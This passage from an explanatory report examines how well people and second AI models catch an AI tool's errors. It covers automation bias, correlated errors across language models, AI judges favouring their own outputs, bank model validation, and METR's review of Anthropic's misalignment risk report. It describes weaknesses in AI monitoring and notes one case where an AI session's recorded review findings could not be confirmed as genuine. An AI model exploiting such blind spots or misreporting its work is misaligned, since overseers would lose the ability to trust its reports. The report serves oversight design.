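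Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March from Britain's data-protection regulator, uses this test and will inform a statutory code of practice. According to the privacy-law blog Inside Privacy, the draft says reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, a person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

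The draft also says that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement in its decisions, because it happens before there are any real cases to decide. The same reasoning should apply to a board that approves a mortgage tool, however thoroughly, because no director has considered any applicant. A committee that reviews last quarter's refusals is too late to be involved in them, but it can check whether staff are reviewing applications properly.

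In a May impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". The regulator has also examined automated recruitment and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, expects employers to make sure human involvement is genuine. It found that many employers either had not assessed the data-protection risks before processing candidates' information or had produced assessments that did too little to reduce them.

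### Telling a review from a formality

The AI Act and data-protection law give companies different reasons to overstate the role of their human reviewers. Adding a reviewer does not take a mortgage tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category, but it can take the resulting decisions out of data-protection law's rules on automated decisions if the review is real. A company can therefore benefit from presenting a reviewer's quick click as a real review.

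One exemption from high-risk status covers tools that compare finished human decisions with earlier ones. For this exemption, the Commission's draft requires a "meaningful and comprehensive" review, in which the reviewer considers the material behind the original decision as well as the tool's result. The requirement applies only to that exemption, but it is a sensible standard for reviewers elsewhere. At Merrow, it would mean reading an applicant's bank statements as well as the score.

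Suppose Merrow responds to these rules by having a person review every refusal before the letter goes out. Each reviewer handles 120 refusals in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 3.75 minutes. If the file contains a year of bank statements, this pace is good evidence that the review is a formality, whatever the reviewer's training. Directors can get this evidence without understanding the model, by asking for the number of reviewers and files.

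Merrow's reviewers uphold 99% of the refusals. To test whether the score influences their decisions, the bank could mix 200 refused applications with some approved ones, remove the scores, and give the applications to reviewers who have not seen them before. If these reviewers refuse 194 of the 200 (97%), the high agreement rate mostly reflects the applications themselves. If they refuse only 150 (75%), the score is probably changing the outcome for about a quarter of these applicants.

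That result would suggest that Merrow draws strongly on the score, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it to support their case. It would not prove the tool wrong, because the reviewers might be worse than the tool at judging who can repay a loan. For the board, it would be more useful than the agreement rate alone.

Written reasons are weaker evidence of human review than they used to be, because a reviewer can ask an AI tool to write them. The tool that produced the score could also have written a note saying that the applicant's income was "insufficiently stable". If the note says that the reviewer phoned the applicant's accountant and learned that a large payment was late, it would be harder to produce without doing the work, and someone else could check it.

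### Can people do what the law asks?

Critics argue that oversight rules assume people can oversee AI effectively when they often cannot, and experiments in which reviewers miss an AI's errors support this criticism. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without anyone explaining what the human does. The paper draws on Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that such rules assume "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Green thought the rules could make matters worse by giving government agencies a way to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

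Wilson and colleagues also worry that people lose the GDPR's protection against automated decisions when a human has some involvement in decisions about them. On this view, a weak reviewer can leave an applicant worse off than no reviewer, because the applicant gets neither a careful human decision nor the rights that come with an automated decision. *SCHUFA* and the British test reduce this danger, but an applicant may be unable to find out how long the reviewer spent on the file.

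Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and is sometimes beyond human ability. They propose designing it better, in several layers. Some people check individual outputs, others study the system's performance over weeks and can have it retrained, and compliance staff enforce legal requirements. At Merrow, someone reviewing a single refusal based on irregular income might see nothing odd, while an analyst comparing thousands could notice that self-employed applicants were doing badly. The paper also offers a template for documenting who does what, which would be more informative to a board than an organisation chart.

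This is a good answer to the claim that human oversight is hopeless, but a weaker defence of the current law. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether overseers reduce harm, and Article 14 does not clearly require a company to measure that. Regulators and courts could read the word "effectively" as requiring it. If they did, Merrow's first arrangement would do badly, because its reviewers corrected only 10 of the 200 wrongful refusals, or 5%.

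## Experiments on whether people or a second model catch an AI's errors

The Merrow Bank example, in which mortgage reviewers corrected only 10 of 200 wrongful refusals, is fictional, but researchers have run many experiments on how often real people catch an AI's mistakes. Most participants were doctors or people doing small paid tasks online, and few were company directors. Newer experiments use a second AI model as the reviewer, which costs much less than hiring people. A company could present the second model's review to its board as an independent check.

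### When the advice is wrong

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

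The researchers only simulated the product, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real tool that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases. Older research on conventional medical software found a smaller effect. A 2017 meta-analysis of earlier studies estimated that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology. If clinicians would otherwise misjudge 20 cases in 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

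Correct and incorrect AI advice have opposite effects on people's accuracy, so an average can hide both. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI advice. The article also cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists, who include most directors on most of the papers they read, agree with wrong advice more often.

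The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A mortgage reviewer who has to explain every reversal to a sales manager is in a similar position, because each correction takes extra work.

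It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and they showed the bias, so expertise does not guarantee protection against it, at least once people have come to trust a tool.

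### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

Wilson and colleagues report that Ben Green, in his 2022 review of government oversight policies, also argued that no empirical evidence showed the policies improved decisions. Later research is less negative than Green's review, but it doesn't show that the policies improve decisions.

The largest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing something. Tasks where people created content had an estimated gain, but it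 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The results depended largely on whether people or the AI was better at the task. In one pair of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

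If the hotel-review AI improved to 90% accuracy and people using it reached 80%, they would be less accurate than the AI but still more accurate than before. It therefore doesn't follow from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues infer.

If a person and an AI together perform worse than the better of the two alone, that does not necessarily mean oversight failed. Gaube and colleagues treat catching an AI's errors as a more modest goal than outperforming both the person and the AI. A bank could reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy from reviewers who reliably stop rare disasters, but it would need evidence that they do.

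Trials with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises two later trials. In the 2025 trial, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

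These trials mostly measured average scores, which don't show how a reviewer does when the tool is wrong. A board that relies on the reviewer as a safeguard needs to know this.

### Fifty wrong decisions in a thousand

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors, regardless of their cause, finds 40 and leaves 10. Another reviewer is equally skilled but shares the blind spots behind half of the tool's errors, so she misses those 25. She catches 80% of the other 25 and misses 5, which leaves 30 errors, three times as many as the first reviewer left.

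The general formula is:

errors left = N × P(error) × P(miss | error)

Here N is the number of decisions, and P(miss | error) is the probability that the reviewer misses a given error. If the reviewer shares a fraction s of the tool's blind spots and misses a fraction m of the other errors, then P(miss | error) = s + (1 − s)m. This is 0.2 for the independent reviewer and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the one that shares half the tool's blind spots.

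| Who reviews the 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 |
| One independent reviewer | 40 | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers | 48 | 2 |
| One reviewer who shares half the blind spots | 20 | 30 |
| Two reviewers who share the same half | 24 | 26 |

Adding people who share the same blind spots soon stops helping, and at least 25 errors will remain however many of them the bank hires. A reader can't tell from an organisation chart with three layers of review whether the system is very good or always leaves at least 25 errors.

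The reviewers would also appear equally good if the bank tested them on errors unlike the ones its tool makes, because each would catch about 80%. They would differ only on the tool's own mistakes. If they performed like the radiologists, an assumption made only for illustration, the most experienced group would miss about 55% of the tool's errors and the least experienced about 80%, leaving 27 and 40 of the 50 errors undetected.

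Reviewers can also add errors by overturning correct decisions. The reviewer with shared blind spots fixes 20 errors, so she makes the results worse overall if she overturns more than about 2.1% of the 950 correct decisions (20/950). For the independent reviewer, the threshold is about 4.2%. People may have made the results worse in this way with the hotel reviews, where they overruled a tool that was usually right. These thresholds treat a missed error and a wrongly overturned decision as equally bad, which is a simplification, because in a bank the two rarely cost the same.

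### What helps reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that search software for security flaws. There is a statistical reason to expect this, because a person who has seen the AI's answer no longer judges independently of it, and combining independent human and AI judgments reliably produces better results than either alone (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*). Merrow's analysts read the tool's recommendation before the payment history. Reversing the order would slow them down, because they would also have to work through the easy alerts properly.

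People also need to learn when they were wrong. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only 10 included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases and had no practice. Results tended to be better where participants received feedback. When the AI explained its answers and participants received feedback, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31.

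This makes the 2024 result look less discouraging, but it is tentative, because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Other differences between them could explain the pattern. Useful feedback is also scarce in real oversight. When a Merrow analyst clears a laundering payment, usually no one tells the analyst it was a mistake. The bank would have to create the feedback by giving analysts old cases with known errors and then showing them what they missed. A board that approved a takeover may wait five years to find out whether it was right, and the answer may still be disputed.

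In 2023, the consulting firm BCG found that people given 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT, including its limitations, did worse on a business problem than people given none. The training had made them overconfident, as McGlauflin (2023) reported in Fortune. More recent work, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, suggests that doctors benefit more from AI when they are trained to use it. Practising on real mistakes probably prepares people better than half an hour of warnings.

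*Stuck on Suggestions* describes research as divided on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, but some workloads are clearly too heavy for careful review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. That is sensible, but it will not uncover a weakness that nobody knows about.

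Accountability also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. More accountability may not always help, because a reviewer who expects to be blamed for wrongly overruling the tool, but forgiven for wrongly following it, has a good reason to agree with it.

### What a written explanation is worth

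Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, between experiments with AI explanations and those without, although companies often hope that a tool's explanations will help people spot its mistakes. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

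*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Suppose Merrow's tool writes that a payment is wages because the sender has a contract with a named payroll company. An analyst can check this by phoning the company. If the tool instead writes that the payment "follows a typical payroll pattern", she can check only the payment history she already had, and the confident sentence may make her less inclined to read it. The paper also cites recent work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject but learned the least.

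Reviewers may also treat the explanation as a record of how the tool reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the reasons they write down weaker evidence of how they reached their answers. An auditor can still check the claims in a written explanation. For example, if the payroll contract exists, it is good evidence regardless of why the tool mentioned it.

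### Two models making the same mistake

At Merrow, the anti-money-laundering tool re-tested the alerts it had cleared and misread wages in the same way again. Having a different model do the re-test would help only if that model made different mistakes, and much of the recent research suggests that different models make many of the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, where most questions had 10 options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even when different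 companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often models would agree by chance. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a checker of the same generation may miss a larger share of them. The total number missed can still fall. If a tool's errors dropped from 50 to 10 while the share its checker missed rose from 30% to 60%, the number missed would fall from 15 to 6. But the checker would contribute less to that result, and its approval would be weaker evidence that a particular decision was right.

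Asking more models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

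Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in 11. People disagree about many of the sentences used, so the models would probably make fewer errors on clearer questions.

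Results are similar in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote ignored models in the minority. A bank that used several models might learn more by sending their disagreements to a person than by counting votes, although this wouldn't help with questions they all got wrong.

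Forecasting is closer to what a board does, and the models' errors overlap even more there. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among people is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. So if three directors use chatbots from three different companies to prepare for a takeover vote, they may arrive with much the same mistaken forecast and be reassured that they agree.

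### Models grading their own answers

A model that checks its own work can also rate it too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this by asking medical AI models to rank answers, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked that same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer matters because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

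The models showed this preference even when they were not told who had written each answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them does not appear to be a useful safeguard. Removing the written scoring guide did not weaken the bias. The paper describes the effect as a model's affinity for its own kind of output rather than recognition of its own name.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models also favour others from the same family, and Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to any model that makes similar mistakes. In one of their examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher (51% to 41%) on a multiple-choice version with known answers. Shared errors can explain much of this, because a judge that has the same false belief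 as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as right.

*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, however, used leading models as judges and found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families. A tool that gives its own summaries high marks may therefore be right, but a board can't tell until somebody compares those marks with marks given by people who have read the full papers.

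### Would another developer's model be more independent?

A model from a different developer is a somewhat more independent checker, but the gain may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true or false claims. They used 15 models from five families and measured how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. This rate follows an exact formula:

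false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from the models' tendency to err together.

If a tool and its checker each accepted 100 of 1,000 false claims and their errors were unrelated, they would both accept only about 10 of the same claims. In one of the study's measurements, which read the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. At those values, the tool and checker would both accept about 42 of the false claims if they came from the same family and about 33 if they came from different families, which is still far more than 10.

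A more accurate checker from the same family could do better. If it accepted only 50 of the false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the two models would both accept about 29 of them. But greater accuracy tends to bring greater correlation. If the correlation rose to 0.45, they would both accept 34, which would remove the advantage.

These examples hold the models' accuracy fixed, but accuracy varies between real pairs of models. In the study, the rate of false agreement within model families was 9.8% by one method and 8.4% by another. Between families, it was 8.9% by both methods. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A bank that chooses a checker only because a different company made it could therefore end up with a worse one. It would do better to measure how many of its own tool's known errors each candidate catches.

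Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both statements true, they share an error. But the check misses errors when the models consistently label the false statement true and the true one false. Merrow's tool, for example, would pass if it labeled "the laundering payments were wages" true and "the payments were something else" false.

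In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on work closer to what an office produces. An AI model wrote 30 items, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by another developer's model together found about 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%) and missed about 65. Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, found about 64 (42.7%).

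The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work, so a company that buys a cheap second model for the sake of independence may not get a better review.

Song's experiment also had a version of the circularity problem. An AI session had run the original model's reviews and transcribed the results into files without keeping the raw output. When Song audited the records, 92% of the findings from one set of reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that these findings were genuine, so he excluded them. The remaining same-model records are also unverified, which weakens the comparison. A bank that lets its tool write up its own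 tests would face the same problem, and might have no one to check the script.

### AI boards and AI-assisted executives

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, in which six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots worked from the same agenda. Human experts and AI assessors then graded the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts and the fairness of the process. The AI board did better on almost everything. The assessors thought the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and showed little sign of having engaged with the board papers. They credited the AI board with citing figures and reconciling discrepancies between them, but found it weaker on the informal and interpersonal side of governance.

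The experiment had only one AI board, so it can't show how much another would have differed. The AI assessors may have favoured the AI board for the reasons already described, although the human experts were impressed as well. It is also unclear how relevant the result is to oversight. A board can score highly on these criteria by discussing its papers clearly and thoroughly, even if the papers omit the most important fact. Merrow's quarterly report contained no discrepancies, so a board of chatbots would have had nothing to reconcile and might have approved it quickly.

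INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, recommends AI boards as planning tools to rehearse discussions and test options, and predicts that human boards will remain. Valery Yakubovich, one of the lead researchers, told Stern that AI mistakes can escalate quickly and asked "where to put people in the loop so they catch that". The experiment was not designed to answer his question.

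A simulation in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because its designers knew which of 154 business proposals were sound. An AI adviser analysed each proposal, and boards made up of language models with different levels of trust in AI voted on it. Every board received the same analysis, so the researchers could isolate the effect of that trust. The same design could test the circularity problem if someone put a mistake in the adviser's analysis and counted how many board members noticed. But because the members are also language models, they might be more likely than human directors to miss the same mistakes as the adviser.

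*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. The peer groups became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Everyone was forecasting the same share, so a sudden rise in its price could have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate. The increase in confidence is stronger evidence than the change in accuracy because it doesn't depend on what the price did next.

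### How far the results apply to directors

Directors differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors. They discuss decisions as a group, can question the manager responsible, and have their reputations at stake, unlike online workers paid by the task. But they handle many subjects outside their expertise, see few cases of any one kind, and seldom learn quickly whether they were right. The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, points out that executives face shifting problems that nobody has defined for them, often with poor data, whereas participants in a laboratory get a well-defined question.

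Field trials avoid some of these limits, but their measurements are weaker. Stadler and Reeves, in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, concluded from the year-long trial in Giesswein's executive meetings that AI was valuable because it differs from humans. In New Zealand, an AI expert placed a non-voting AI director beside a human board. The Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* reports that the board's members wanted to know whether they could trust their decision-making process. Neither trial could measure what share of the AI's errors the people caught, because nobody had a list of the errors.

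Most of the experiments on people also study only whether they follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* calls this an error of commission and distinguishes it from an error of omission, where people miss a problem the tool did not flag. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the mammogram, but Merrow's directors never saw the 360 payments that raised no alert. Findings about wrong advice may therefore understate the risk from a tool that filters what reaches the board.

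Directors probably over-rely on AI in some of the same situations as doctors do, especially when the tool is usually right and its output is hard to check. But a radiologist's miss rate is probably a poor estimate of an audit committee's. None of these experiments gave directors an AI summary with known omissions and counted how many they noticed, so a board that wants its own figure for P(miss | error) will have to measure it on its own papers.

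## Independent checks in bank model validation and METR's review of Anthropic

Directors who cannot measure how many of an AI tool's errors people miss can ask someone who neither built nor uses the tool to check it. American regulators have expected banks to test their statistical models this way since 2011. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, review its claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Neither check is completely independent, because banks pay their own validators and Anthropic supplied most of METR's evidence.

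### Effective challenge

A bank model turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the harm that wrong or misused models can do. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by competent people who did not build it and have the standing to force changes.

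Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work separately from the developers and gain nothing by approving a model. They need enough technical skill to find a flaw, and enough authority and support from senior managers to get it fixed. Merrow Bank's compliance manager checked the numbers in the quarterly paper against the tool's own dashboard, then signed the paper. The manager could presumably have refused to sign, but the check required no knowledge of how the tool worked, so the signature was not effective challenge.

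Validation, the formal testing of a model, had three parts. Validators assessed whether the design made sense, which at Merrow would include asking why the tool treats payments from newly opened business accounts as wages. They monitored whether the model still worked as customers and products changed. They also compared its output with what later happened, a step called outcomes analysis. This is easier for loans than for laundering, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers did not repay but may never learn which of the payments it cleared were criminal. Most of the laundering it confirms comes from alerts, so a test based on confirmed cases would make Merrow's tool look good.

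SR 11-7 let developers do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically. Separate reporting lines helped, but the guidance told banks to judge independence by what validators did and what resulted. If a validation team has approved 60 models in a row without conditions, the models may be excellent or the team may be timid. Directors can get some idea of which by asking what problems the validators have found.

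The board set up the overall approach, left the daily work to senior managers and received regular reports on significant model risk. The reports covered individual models and the bank as a whole, because models that use the same data can fail together. Internal auditors checked that the process worked, without repeating the validators' tests.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based and tailored to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

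The main ideas of SR 11-7 seem to have survived. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, still lists conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and the validation of vendor products. A summary of the FDIC's notice, regalert.today's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also mentions effective independent challenge. The summary is wrong to say that the regulators "require" these practices. According to the OCC, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it.

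The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It does apply to other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If Merrow were an American bank of that size, the part of its tool that scores payments would probably count as a model. But if a language model writes the notes recommending that analysts clear alerts and drafts the audit committee's quarterly paper, the guidance would not cover that part. Validators could test the scores thoroughly without ever examining the text through which analysts and directors learn about them.

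The regulators had some reason not to write detailed expectations for a technology that changes every few months. Merrow could still apply effective challenge to the whole tool, and it must report suspicious payments whatever the guidance covers. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators also plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, but had not done so by July. For now, bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves, according to an article in American Banker. A director who hears that the bank's models follow the regulators' guidance should ask which parts of the tool that statement covers.

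### What Britain expects of a bank's board

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published its own principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. SS1/23 has no general exclusion for generative AI. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a tool that produces a written assessment instead of a number.

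Directors have more duties under SS1/23 than they had under SR 11-7. They approve the bank's framework for managing model risk and set its model risk appetite, which is the amount of model risk they will accept. They receive regular reports comparing the bank's model risk with that appetite. They should also be able to challenge the output of the most important models, so they need to know when each model works, what would happen if it performed badly and what the bank would do about it. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework.

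Merrow's committee would struggle to do this, because it knows how many alerts the tool raised but not when the tool stops working. A numerical risk appetite might help. Suppose the directors accept no more than 10 missed laundering payments for every 100,000 payments below the alert threshold. The actual figure was about 36 (360 in 998,000), more than three times the limit. The committee would find this out only if someone estimated the figure without relying on the tool.

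### When the validators use AI too

There seems to be little public evidence on how often bank validators use AI, but they have an obvious reason to, because finding rare errors by hand takes a long time. Only about one in 2,800 of the payments below Merrow's threshold belonged to the laundering scheme. Validators would need to sample about 8,300 of those payments at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the scheme. At 10 minutes each, checking them would take nearly 1,400 hours, even if the validators recognised laundering whenever they saw it.

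The validators might instead ask an AI model to read the sample and flag anything odd. If that model shares the tool's blind spot, as even another company's model might, it will flag none of the laundering payments, and the validators will report that they tested 8,300 payments and found nothing.

Validators can reduce the work without using AI if they know where to look. The employers' complaints in Merrow's board pack would give them a reason to start with newly opened business accounts. If those accounts made 40,000 of the payments below the threshold, including all 360 from the scheme, a sample of about 330 would be enough, which would take 55 hours to read.

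AI does less damage to independence where people can check its work against something other than another model. For example, if AI writes the code that draws the random sample, a second validator can read the code and run it again. Using AI to decide which payments are laundering is riskier because the rest of the test depends on that decision. People who investigate payments should make it before they see any model's output.

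An outside firm's reviewers don't work for the bank, but they may use the same vendor's model. Merrow could receive matching reports from its validators and a consultant because the same model had read the payments for both. A regulator could also miss errors that banks share. It might notice one bank with unusual results among ten, but none would look unusual if the same model missed payroll laundering at all of them. A board can ask an outside firm which models it uses and which judgments it leaves to them, preferably before signing the contract.

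### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic risk from the company's Claude models was low. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in the previous report to "low" in this one, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security aspects.

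METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, as a best guess. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

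How long METR's agreement remains useful depends on why METR agreed. Suppose Merrow lets its tool clear only very small payments. An outside reviewer could agree that a large loss is unlikely without thinking that the tool is accurate or that the analysts catch its mistakes. If the bank then let the tool clear payments of any size, the reviewer's conclusion would no longer apply, even though the tool was the same. Anthropic's models also change, and METR was already evaluating a newer one by September.

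METR's reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have known this. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

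Anthropic had also given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A board could copy this arrangement by having someone independent compare managers' full report with the shortened one in the board pack and tell directors whether the cuts changed its meaning.

Knowing that an outside reviewer agreed is not enough without knowing why, as a review from May shows. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including the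 results of its own tests.

### Claude's part in checking Claude

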